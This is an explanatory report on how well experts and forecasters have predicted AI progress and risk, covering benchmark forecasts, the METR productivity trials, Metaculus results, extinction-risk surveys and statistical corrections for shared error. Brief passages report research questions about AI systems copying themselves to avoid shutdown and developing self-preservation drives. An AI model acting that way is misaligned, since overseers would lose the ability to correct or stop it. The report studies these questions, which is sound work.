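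The revenue question had a similar flaw, because its figure for OpenAI dated from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the three companies' combined revenue at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold. Applying that growth to the newer figure gives about $22 billion, which removes 40% of the error. The rest of the error came from underestimating growth, since revenue grew nearly fivefold in a year.

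The starting figure for SWE-bench Verified may have been too high. Some respondents reasoned from o3's announced score of 72%, which Binksmith and colleagues rejected because they understood it to be the best of five attempts. OpenAI measured the FrontierMath score of 24% itself, and Epoch AI's highest figure for the same model was about 19%. In all four cases, the forecasts erred in the same direction as the figure they started from. Four cases are weak evidence, but an outdated number in a questionnaire is a source of shared error that an organiser can fix.

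Many respondents also shared the mistaken assumption that AI developers would avoid publishing high Cybench scores, since a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny.

### OpenAI's risk levels

The survey also included four questions about OpenAI's safety framework, which rated the danger of its models as low, medium, high or critical in each of four areas. Respondents gave the probability that each rating would rise by the end of 2025.

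| Area | Rise in question | Median probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | OpenAI dropped the category |

All three ratings that OpenAI kept went up. The median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26 on these three questions, slightly worse than the 0.25 for always forecasting 50%. But if the outcomes were independent, the forecasts would imply a 12% chance that all three would rise, so the result is only weak evidence that respondents underestimated the risks.

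The weapons question also took some judgment to settle. OpenAI replaced its framework in April 2025, and the following month Binksmith and colleagues expected they would have to leave the question unresolved, but the final scoring counted it as a "yes". Epoch AI explains that many respondents had doubted that a model could devise a truly new threat, which still seems correct. But they had not expected models to give novices useful help, and that help was enough for a high rating.

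### Short and long timelines

People who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. On the benchmark questions, the early group averaged −0.014 and the late group +0.059, where higher is better and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39).

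Respondents who expected HLMI after 2030, the median date, forecast the benchmarks just as well as the others. The AI Futures Project, which helped design the survey, remarks that a naive reading of the accurate benchmark forecasts would put HLMI on track for 2030, but the same reasoning would support the later dates too. People can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still give HLMI dates decades apart because they disagree about how much high scores matter, and a year of benchmark results does little to settle that disagreement.

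### The trial of AI programming tools

The clearest case of experts expecting too much of AI comes from METR, the evaluator that devised the time-horizon measure. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI tools made skilled programmers faster. The 16 participants had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years.

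The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, which took two hours on average. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI for it. Because the tasks were defined before the toss, AI could not make the developers look more productive by writing longer code or splitting the work into more pieces. Most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude models, which were among the best available between February and June 2025.

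Becker and colleagues also described the experiment in detail to outside experts and paid them for accurate forecasts of its result.

| Source | Effect of AI on time taken |
|---|---|
| 34 economists, forecast | 39% less |
| 54 machine-learning experts, forecast | 38% less |
| The developers, forecast | 24% less |
| The developers, estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

The economists and the machine-learning experts had very different training but gave almost the same forecast, and both were wrong by nearly 60 percentage points. No weighted average of the three groups' forecasts would have predicted a slowdown.

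The developers could generally tell long tasks from short ones, as the times they forecast for tasks with AI had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times. But they misjudged the effect of AI, and experience didn't correct the mistake. Screen recordings showed that with AI they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing instructions, waiting and checking the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

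Sixteen developers is a small sample, and the confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%. The forecasting error is more certain than the slowdown, because even if the true slowdown were only 2%, the machine-learning experts would have been wrong by 40 points. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to other kinds of programming. AI may well help more in a small new project than in a million lines of code that the programmer already knows. But the experts had been told which kind of project it was and still expected a large saving. Their 88 forecasts all concerned one outcome, so they count as a single test of directional bias.

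### The follow-up

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. METR (2026) reported in February that ten of the original developers now took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Another 47 new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect.

These figures probably understate the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One admitted to avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. The experiment therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI helped most.

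*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside analysis, estimates a speed-up of about 20% under assumptions chosen to favour a large effect.

METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but it could not tell from its data by how much. The original forecasts were still wrong, because they concerned the tools of early 2025. However, the follow-up suggests that the experts may have been right about where the tools were heading and expected the gains too soon. The 38% time saving that the machine-learning experts predicted lies at the edge of the later interval for the original developers, and the true saving may be larger than METR measured.

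Programmers' own estimates of how much AI helps them are still doubtful evidence. From February to April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. On three questions about the value of their work, the medians ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. For March 2025, when the first trial was under way, their median estimate was 1.3 times. The developers in that trial had believed AI sped them up by a similar amount, but they were in fact slower with it.

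METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the trial. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented. Forecasters who rely on such reports would all tend to overestimate how useful AI is.

### Metaculus questions about AI

Metaculus has a longer record. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) cites a July 2021 review of 64 resolved AI questions, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected progress too soon. Prieto then examined a cash-prize tournament that the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019. By June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had clear answers.

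For each question, Prieto noted where the actual value fell within the range that forecasters had considered possible. If forecasts lean towards slow progress, outcomes will tend to fall in the upper part of the range. Across all the questions they were spread evenly, so there was no sign of an overall bias. The separate categories looked different:

- Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks.
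- They overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers.
- They slightly overestimated economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, but chance could explain this.

The gap between the benchmark questions and the questions about computing and papers was too large to be due to chance, at least if the questions were independent. The overall result therefore hid errors in opposite directions, much as overestimates for games and robots offset underestimates for language in the 2016 survey of AI researchers.

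The overestimates are the weaker finding. The largest errors about computing came from a jump in the price of graphics chips, which Prieto attributes to pandemic shortages and demand from cryptocurrency miners. Several forecasts missed for this one reason, so they are effectively a single error. Other questions concerned the world's fastest supercomputers, which then mostly ran scientific simulations rather than AI. Counts of papers over six months depend partly on when conferences fall. Prieto was about 80% confident that forecasters really had underestimated progress on benchmarks, but expected them to learn from the error.

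Accuracy did not improve with the number of forecasters, which ranged from about 25 to 100 per question. We would expect this if their errors were correlated.

Metaculus published its own analysis of 152 AI questions in 2023. On the 64 yes-or-no questions, the community's forecast had a Brier score of 0.207, better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. A Brier score does not show which way the forecasts erred.

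### Whether the subject determines the direction

One explanation for these mixed results is that AI improves quickly on tests but changes the world slowly. Forecasters who overlook this difference would underestimate benchmark scores and overestimate real-world effects. The Metaculus tournament, the programming trial and the question about public concern all fit this explanation.

Revenue is an exception, because it is a real effect that grew much faster than forecast. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey, made the opposite errors. She writes in Planned Obsolescence that she overestimated nearly every benchmark but predicted revenue of only about $17 billion. The trial suggests that revenue can grow faster than measured usefulness because people will pay for a tool that seems to save time or effort, even if measurements show no time saved. Developers in the trial believed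 that AI was saving them time, some found the work less effortful, and many kept using Cursor.

Benchmark forecasts also don't always err in the same direction. In February 2025, 15 people on Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) had a median forecast of 65.7%, which was 25 points too high. The FrontierMath forecast on Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* was still 59.8% that November. The survey's forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 9 points too high, while those for Cybench and revenue were too low. Raising these benchmark forecasts to correct for the errors Prieto found would have made the FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified forecasts worse. These were small groups, and some members may not have updated old forecasts.

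### Whether the panel determines the direction

The other explanation is that the direction of the error depends on who takes part. AI Digest's readers expected rapid progress and did well on benchmarks, whereas LEAP's broader panel underestimated progress on difficult programming problems. The staff of the AI Futures Project expected even faster progress. They wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and then improves very quickly. In February 2026 they estimated that actual progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario (AI Futures Project, 2026). Three of them also took part in the survey for 2025, and their worst results relative to other respondents were on benchmarks where they had expected too much progress.

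Who was surveyed only partly explains the errors. Even AI Digest's enthusiasts expected only half of the actual revenue. In the programming trial, economists made the same mistake as machine-learning experts. The panels also answered different questions over different periods, and forecasting one year ahead is easier than forecasting five. The o3 announcement moved the median FrontierMath forecast by about 40 points within one survey, so recent news can affect a forecast as much as the choice of forecasters.

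A new edition of the AI Digest survey closed on 25 January 2026. It covered benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work, and its results will not be complete until the year ends. One of Cotra's separate forecasts for 2026 has already resolved. She was about 80% sure that AI would solve the hardest problem at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. In July, AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (2026) reported that two Chinese companies' systems had earned full marks. Lowering her forecast to correct for her excessive optimism about benchmarks in 2025 would have made it less accurate.

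## Estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI

Estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction cannot be checked against an outcome, whereas forecasts of next year's benchmark scores soon can be. The median estimates from several groups range from 0.38% to 10%, partly because the groups were asked different questions.

### The questions and the answers

In 2023 AI Impacts asked nearly all its respondents to assume that HLMI will exist and to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity. The worst was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Grace and colleagues report a median of 5% for this outcome and a mean of 9%, which is higher because some people gave very large figures. Each respondent also answered one of three randomly assigned questions about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

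In the XPT, participants estimated the chance of extinction alone, which the organisers defined as a population below 5,000. In May and June 2026, the LEAP panel estimated the chance of a less extreme event, an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). Panelists answered separately for worlds with slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030.

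| Group | Event | Period | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 (2,704 people) | "Extremely bad" outcome, if HLMI exists | No limit | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 (1,321) | AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | No limit | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 (661) | Human inability to control AI causes extinction or disempowerment | No limit | 10% |
| AI researchers, 2023 (655) | AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 100 years | 5% |
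| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction | By 2100 | 0.38% |
| XPT AI experts, 2022 | AI causes extinction | By 2100 | 3% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI-related catastrophe, after slow progress | By 2100 | 2% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI-related catastrophe, after rapid progress | By 2100 | 10% |

The AI Impacts questions also cover outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that extinction itself may account for only a small part of the probability respondents gave, since some wrote that they had other disasters in mind. Reports of "a 5% chance of extinction" therefore go beyond what the surveyed researchers said.

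The highest AI Impacts median, 10% for extinction or disempowerment caused by losing control of AI, is also hard to reconcile with the others. Another group of respondents gave a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment caused by AI advances in any way, which cannot be less likely because it includes loss of control. The share of people who answered at least 10% was similar in both groups, at 47% for the broader question and 51% for the narrower one. This small difference, which could be due to chance, was enough to double the median because answers cluster at round numbers.

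### What agreement and disagreement can show

The median answers to four differently worded questions were similar, which suggests that AI researchers' opinion is fairly stable. It could still be inaccurate, because an error common to the whole field would affect all four medians.

Waiting until 2100 would do little to show which forecast of extinction risk was more accurate. The forecasts can be scored only if humanity survives. In that case, a forecast of 0.38% would have a Brier score of 0.00001 and a forecast of 3% would have one of 0.0009, both close to the best possible score of 0. Survival would favour the lower forecast by odds of only 1.03 to 1, because the two forecasts gave it probabilities of 99.62% and 97%.

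A gap between groups is more informative. The XPT's superforecasters and AI experts answered the same question, and their medians differ by a factor of eight. If a group's error is the distance between its median and the probability that the available evidence supports, at least one group is wrong by a factor of 2.8 or more. In a large group, an error of that size in the median must be mostly shared among the members.

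The argument holds only if the gap between AI experts and superforecasters is too large to be due to chance, and few AI experts took part. The 95% confidence interval for the AI experts' median runs from 0.49% to 10%, which slightly overlaps the superforecasters' interval of 0.10% to 0.75%. But the intervals for two other groups in the tournament don't overlap the superforecasters'. Specialists in existential risk gave a median of 4.75%, with an interval from 1.9% to 14%, and nuclear and biology experts gave a median of 2%, with an interval from 1% to 4%.

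A later project produced a much wider gap. In spring 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 AI risk sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and 11 concerned experts for eight weeks of reading and debate. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The final medians differed by a factor of about 167, so whatever the true probability is, at least one of them was wrong by a factor of about 13 or more.

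The institute chose these people because they disagreed, so the gap doesn't measure how much experts disagree in general. Unequal information is unlikely to explain the gap, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. We can't tell from the gap which group is wrong, and both may be wrong in the same direction.

### Reasons to suspect that the estimates are too high

People who worry about AI may be more willing to answer questions about it. An extreme example is a talk at Harvard in March 2026 on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where 89 audience members completed surveys before and after. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that their median estimate after the talk was a 70% chance of extinction or severe disempowerment if AI development continues unimpeded. That audience was clearly not representative of the public,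 but milder selection is harder to notice.

The XPT has a similar problem. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* point out that 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, so those who stayed may have been unusually interested in the subject.

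Only 15% of the researchers AI Impacts invited in 2023 took part, but AI Impacts gives several reasons to doubt that concerned people inflated the result. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey, so few can have quit because of the extinction questions. Even if the 5% who didn't finish were the least concerned people, and another 5% of the least concerned had skipped the final extinction question, the medians would still be 5%.

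The best reply to the objection that the survey overrepresents people worried about AI risk comes from its least engaged respondents. AI Impacts asked respondents how much they had thought about the social effects of machines smarter than people. Those who answered "a little" or "very little", who are unlikely to be campaigners against AI risk, gave the same median probability of extinction or disempowerment as everyone else, 5%.

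These replies make it unlikely that a committed minority produced the 5% figure. But the 85% who never replied could still differ from those who did, because a vague invitation doesn't remove every reason for declining. On the question about "extremely bad" outcomes, 42% of respondents gave less than 5%. If 52% of those who didn't reply would also have given less than 5%, the median for everyone invited would be below 5%. So a moderate difference between the two groups could lower the median, though perhaps only slightly.

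Some known differences in participation, however, lowered the estimate. Researchers with first degrees from Asia were less likely than average to take part, and those who did had higher median estimates of the risk of extinction or disempowerment.

AI Impacts disputes another suspicion, that people say "5%" when they mean "very unlikely". It argues that someone who believes the chance is 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and it would be odd if they all meant tiny probabilities too.

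This is a good argument against the idea that 5% stands for one in a million, but it doesn't rule out smaller distortions. Someone who would settle on 2% after careful thought might well write 5%. Round answers can also hide changes of opinion. The median for "extremely bad" outcomes was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, even though between the last two surveys the share of respondents giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38% and the mean fell from 14% to 9%.

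### Percentages and odds

The most dramatic evidence that asking for percentages inflates estimates of small risks comes from the public rather than experts. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for the percentage chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 5%. In a follow-up survey of the same sample, it showed people examples of other probabilities, such as a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, then asked them to fill in X in "1 in X". The median was 1 in 15 million. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”* points out that this is 750,000 times lower than the first estimate. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 2% in the first survey and 1 in 30 million in the second.

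The follow-up changed both the answer format and the examples people saw first, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Format matters by itself. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) explains that people generally perceive "5%" as less risky than "1 in 20", though they are the same number. Someone with a vague sense of small danger would then choose a larger number when answering in percentages. The examples may have pushed answers down further by making one in a million look like an ordinary reply.

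The lower figure is not necessarily the better one. It means that the median respondent rated human extinction from any cause, over more than 70 years, as less likely than a random newborn becoming US president, which was one of the examples and was given as 1 in 10 million. The XPT's superforecasters, who are used to working with probabilities, put the risk of extinction at 1%. Most of the graduates probably had no definite probability in mind before they saw the question.

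This experiment does not show the effect on experts. Superforecasters answering in percentages put the risk of AI extinction below 1%, so practised forecasters can use small numbers in that format. AI Impacts adds that respondents who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave figures similar to or somewhat higher than those of other respondents. If people answered 5% only because they had trouble expressing a minuscule risk, we would expect those who had thought more about it to give lower figures. One LEAP report author has said that the panel includes tests of such effects, which should be more informative about experts than the survey of graduates.

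### Reasons to suspect that the estimates are too low

People whose careers depend on AI may be reluctant to conclude that it is dangerous. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) asked 111 AI researchers and professionals whether "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Industry workers averaged 3.57, academics 3.27 and AI safety researchers 1.57. This order fits the incentives, since safety researchers' work matters more if the danger is real. But only about 18 industry workers and ten safety researchers replied, and people choose their field partly because of what they already believe.

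*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have mentioned probabilities of roughly 10% to 25% in interviews, well above the median researcher's 5%, while continuing to build the technology. Incentives may distort what people say about AI risk, but it isn't clear whether they raise or lower the estimates.

A more specific reason for doubt is that forecasters relied on base rates, the frequencies of similar events in the past. In the 2023 debate, the sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the many large animals that died out after humans, a more intelligent species, reached their continents. Neither precedent includes a machine more capable than people. Many of LEAP's panelists had likewise judged AI's chances of solving the Millennium Prize Problems by mathematicians' slow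 progress on them, little more than a year before Anthropic's Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

The sceptics could fairly reply that long theoretical arguments about the future have a poor record, and that extinction is a far more extreme outcome than a mathematical proof. That is a good reason for a low estimate, but it doesn't justify every low estimate. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a tiny calculated risk is suspect if the calculation itself is more likely than that to be wrong. If A stands for "the argument is sound", then

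P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe | A) × P(A) + P(catastrophe | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose an argument implies a risk of one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the risk would be 5%. The possibility of a flaw contributes 1% × 5% = 0.05%, so the overall risk is about 1 in 2,000, or 500 times the calculated figure.

The same formula limits how much weight the sceptics could have given to the concerned group's reasoning. That group put the risk at 20%, so even a 1% chance that its reasoning was right would add 0.2% to the sceptics' estimate. The sceptics' median was only 0.12%, which implies a chance of at most 0.6%. Someone could defend that much confidence, but it is a lot to place in one side of an argument between informed people. The formula also lowers estimates near 100%, such as the 99% that Field attributes to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

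Forecasters who underestimate what AI can do may also underestimate the danger. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 biosecurity and biology experts and 22 top generalist forecasters when AI would match a leading team of virologists on a virology test, among other benchmarks. Most expected this only after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Both groups underestimated AI's progress, as experts and generalists had on the XPT's benchmarks.

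LEAP's forecasts show how such a mistake could affect estimates of risk. The panel's median probability of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 is 2% after slow progress and 10% after rapid progress. Leaving moderate progress aside, a person who accepts these medians and gives rapid progress a 30% chance would put the overall risk at 4.4%. With a 60% chance of rapid progress, the overall risk would be 6.8%.

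Between 2022 and 2023, AI researchers as a whole moved their estimated date for high-level machine intelligence 13 years earlier, but their mean probability for "extremely bad" outcomes fell. Some may have seen the new AI systems as evidence that developers could keep AI under control.

### Near-term accuracy and views on risk

The Forecasting Research Institute compared XPT participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of long-term risks. All the correlations were close to zero and none was statistically significant, so accuracy on these questions gives no clear reason to favor either high or low estimates of extinction risk. The test is weak, because few of the questions concerned AI.

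How well participants predicted one another's forecasts did line up with their risk estimates. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* gives these figures for extinction from any cause by 2100:

| Group | Best fifth at predicting others | Worst fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.4% | 7% |
| Experts | 1.1% | 32% |

The people who best predicted others' estimates may have understood other people's arguments better and had good reason to give lower estimates themselves. But people often assume that others think as they do, so someone who gives extinction a 32% chance will probably guess too high for everyone else and end up in the worst fifth, whether or not 32% is reasonable. People with typical views therefore tend to score better on this measure, even if those views contain a shared error.

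Karger and colleagues found that the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it. The believers' own forecasts were extreme only at long range. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence to confirm their beliefs when no result is likely to embarrass them soon. That could explain high estimates, although sceptics who expect no early test could do the same. Short-range results can't settle which side is right, because the two sides' short-range forecasts mostly agreed.

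*Long range subjective probability* (2016) analyses geopolitical forecasts from 1988 and 1997 over periods of up to 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not at predicting changes to national borders. This is some evidence that specialist knowledge can improve forecasts over decades, but we cannot assume that it does for AI.

### Why experts disagree

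Field found two clusters of opinion. One group saw AI as a tool that people can switch off, and the other expected advanced AI to develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation. People in the first group tended to know less about AI safety research. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue similar intermediate ones, such as staying switched on.

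Field suggests that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. But the correlation between knowing this term and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated was only 0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Worry could also lead to familiarity, since worried people have more reason to read about safety. Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short readings, three of them warnings about advanced technology, and opinions barely changed. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but the eight-week debate had a similar result.

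Both sides in that debate thought powerful AI was likely by 2100. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important fields by then. They disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics' median date was 2450. The two groups also differed on how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

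The median estimates were 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group when the forecasts covered a thousand years and a wider range of disasters, including large falls in population or well-being. Much of the disagreement about this century is therefore about timing, on which forecasters have made large errors before.

In the XPT, people who gave higher risks for AI also tended to give higher risks for nuclear weapons and disease, so their estimates seem to partly reflect something more general than their views on AI. If a general outlook pushes all of a person's estimates up or down, a panel that attracts people with one outlook will err in the same direction on every subject.

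### Evidence before a catastrophe

An event can help decide between two views only if they imply different probabilities for it. Suppose the concerned view implies a 60% chance that evaluators will find a certain dangerous ability in AI by 2030, and the sceptical view implies 20%. Someone who starts out thinking the two views equally likely should give the concerned view a 75% chance if evaluators find the ability, because the odds are then 60 to 20, and a 33% chance if they don't, because the odds are then 40 to 80.

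The participants looked for questions whose answers would narrow their disagreement. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would conclude that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down without human help. Sceptics said they would take a real demonstration more seriously than theory, and the concerned group would be reassured if years of progress passed without one. Even so, the institute calculated that one of the top questions would on average narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between the median members of each side by only 1.2 points. Economic effects and most advances in AI ability were worse tests, because they would change few minds about extinction.

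LEAP participants also estimated the probability of a smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute reports medians of 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Both experts and superforecasters give even odds that such an event, if it happens, will happen by 2035. The outcome could show whether the public was too complacent, but it would do little to show whether experts or superforecasters forecast better. Participants mostly expected the disaster to come from faults in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, and neither would be much evidence about whether people can keep control of a highly capable system.

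Both sides in the debate also said they would learn a great deal from whether their peers changed their minds. This is sensible if the peers are responding to new evidence, but if they are mostly responding to one another, the estimates could converge by 2030 without becoming more accurate.

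## Ways to correct for shared error

Researchers can measure how strongly experts' errors are correlated only in subjects where the answers are known, which rules out human extinction. In those subjects, the correlations are often too large for averaging alone to correct, so statisticians have devised methods that use extra information, such as past errors, trends or respondents' guesses about one another's answers.

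### Measured correlations between experts

In *An investigation of dependence in expert judgement studies with multiple experts*, Wilson (2017) analysed every study in the TU Delft database. He found correlations between different experts more often than between one expert's answers to different questions. In the studies where experts were correlated, methods that accounted for the correlation produced better forecasts.

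*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical correlation between the errors of people in a crowd, which limits the effective number of forecasters to 10 at a correlation of 0.1 and 3.3 at 0.3.

Forecasters who share data and methods can have highly correlated errors. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) examined computer models that forecast Covid-19 cases between 2020 and 2022. One cluster of 14 models had an average error correlation of 0.86, which made it equivalent to about 1.15 independent models. Combining forecasts brought an improvement of 34%, compared with a theoretical 97% for unbiased models with uncorrelated errors.

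### Shifting forecasts by the average past error

If a group's forecasts have been ten years too late on average, an organiser can subtract ten years from its next forecast. Removing a constant bias of b lowers the mean squared error by b², so the gain is small unless the bias is large. Spiro asked three AI models for probabilities on 568 resolved yes-or-no questions, and all three leaned towards "yes". GPT-4o's probabilities were 0.118 too high on average, and its Brier score was 0.183. Subtracting 0.118 from every forecast would have improved the score by only about 0.014.

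Platt scaling converts each probability p into log odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], multiplies them by one number and adds another. The organiser chooses both numbers to fit the outcomes of resolved questions. The added number moves all the forecasts up or down, and the multiplier makes them more or less extreme. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of 11 Metaculus analyses, reports that this method improved AI programs' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions.

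Resolved questions about AI progress are fewer and more alike than the questions in those tests. Suppose the errors on ten of them have a correlation of 0.6 because all ten depend on language models. The ten would then count as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.6), or about 1.6, independent questions, and a thousand such questions would count as about 1.7.

Suppose also that the ten forecasts were 10 years too late on average, and that errors on single questions have a standard deviation of 15 years. If the errors were independent, their average would have a standard error of 4.7 years, and the bias would be fairly clear. If the errors had a correlation of 0.6, the standard error would be 12 years, and the late dates could easily result from a single unexpected boom.

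In that case the organiser should make only part of the shift. Let τ be the typical size of a lasting bias in similar groups, in either direction, and let e be the standard error of the average past error. If both follow bell curves, the best shift is

average past error × τ² / (τ² + e²)

When τ is 10 years, the best shift is 8.2 years if the questions are independent and 4.1 years if they are correlated. Subtracting the full 10 years would probably overcorrect.

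Shifting forecasts to correct for a past error, even partially, helps only if the new forecasts share that error. Lengthening or shortening all the predicted waits made the 2016 survey's short-term forecasts less accurate, and in the XPT, forecasts about AI and climate technology erred in opposite directions.

### Widening the range

An organiser who is unsure which way a group errs can keep the central forecast and widen the range around it. Shlyakhter's work on past surprises gives a factor for widening the range. His parameter u, which measures how badly people misjudge their own precision, was about 1 for physical constants and about 3 for population and energy forecasts. In his model, a 95% range should be about twice as wide as stated when u is 1, and about four times as wide when u is 3.

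This factor is hard to apply to dates. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the pooled forecast was a 10% chance of HLMI within 4 years and a 50% chance within 24. Doubling the 20-year gap between those points would put the 10% date 16 years before the survey. Doubling the spread on a logarithmic scale instead raises the ratio between the two waits from 6 to 36, which puts the 10% date eight months after the survey. That is still hard to believe, partly because the pooled forecast already included the disagreement among thousands of respondents, so a factor derived from individual scientists' error bars would count some of that uncertainty twice.

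The right widening factor also varies by subject. In AI Digest's survey for 2025, respondents' 80% ranges for AI companies' revenue contained the outcome 58% of the time. If errors follow a normal curve, those ranges needed to be about 1.6 times as wide to contain it 80% of the time. The ranges for benchmark scores needed little or no widening.

Some organisers push an average probability towards 0% or 100%, reasoning that each person holds only part of the evidence. The less evidence people share, the more justified this is. Suppose three people start at even odds, and evidence then moves each of them to 70%. If their evidence is independent, the combined odds are (7/3)³, or 12.7 to 1, which is a probability of 93%. If all three read the same report, the probability is still 70%, and pushing it higher makes the group overconfident.

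### Weighting experts by performance

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions from their own field. For each question, experts give the three values that they think the answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values create four intervals which, from lowest to highest, should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the answers over many questions if the expert is well calibrated.

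With 20 test questions, that means about 1, 9, 9 and 1 answers. Suppose one expert's counts are 3, 7, 7 and 3. A perfectly calibrated expert would do at least that badly about 10% of the time, so the first expert's accuracy score is 0.10. A second expert with counts of 6, 4, 4 and 6 would score about one in 700,000. The method multiplies this score by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are, so the second expert gets almost no weight unless everyone else did just as badly.

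Scoring the method on the same questions that set the weights would overstate how well it works, so in 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke divided the test questions from 33 studies, using some to set the weights and the rest to check the result. When they used 80% of the questions to set the weights, the weighted forecasts beat equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies on a score that combines accuracy and narrowness of range. The advantage came from narrower ranges, and equal weighting did better on accuracy alone.

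Weighting experts by their performance on test questions can reduce a shared error if some experts have less of it than others, but no weighting can remove it entirely when every expert errs on the same side. The method also assumes that the test questions measure the relevant skill. In AI Digest's survey, weights based on the benchmark questions would hardly have changed the group's HLMI date, because people who predicted early dates did about as well on those questions as people who predicted late ones.

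### Asking what other people will say

Respondents' predictions of one another's answers can reveal evidence that a simple average underweights. In 2017 Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer, which more people give than the group predicted.

Suppose 100 people answer whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 65 wrongly say yes. Those 65 expect 90% of the group to agree with them. The other 35 know the capital is Harrisburg, but they expect 80% to say yes because they know the mistake is common. The average prediction is that 86.5% will say yes and 13.5% will say no. Since 35% actually say no, "no" is the surprisingly popular answer, and it is correct.

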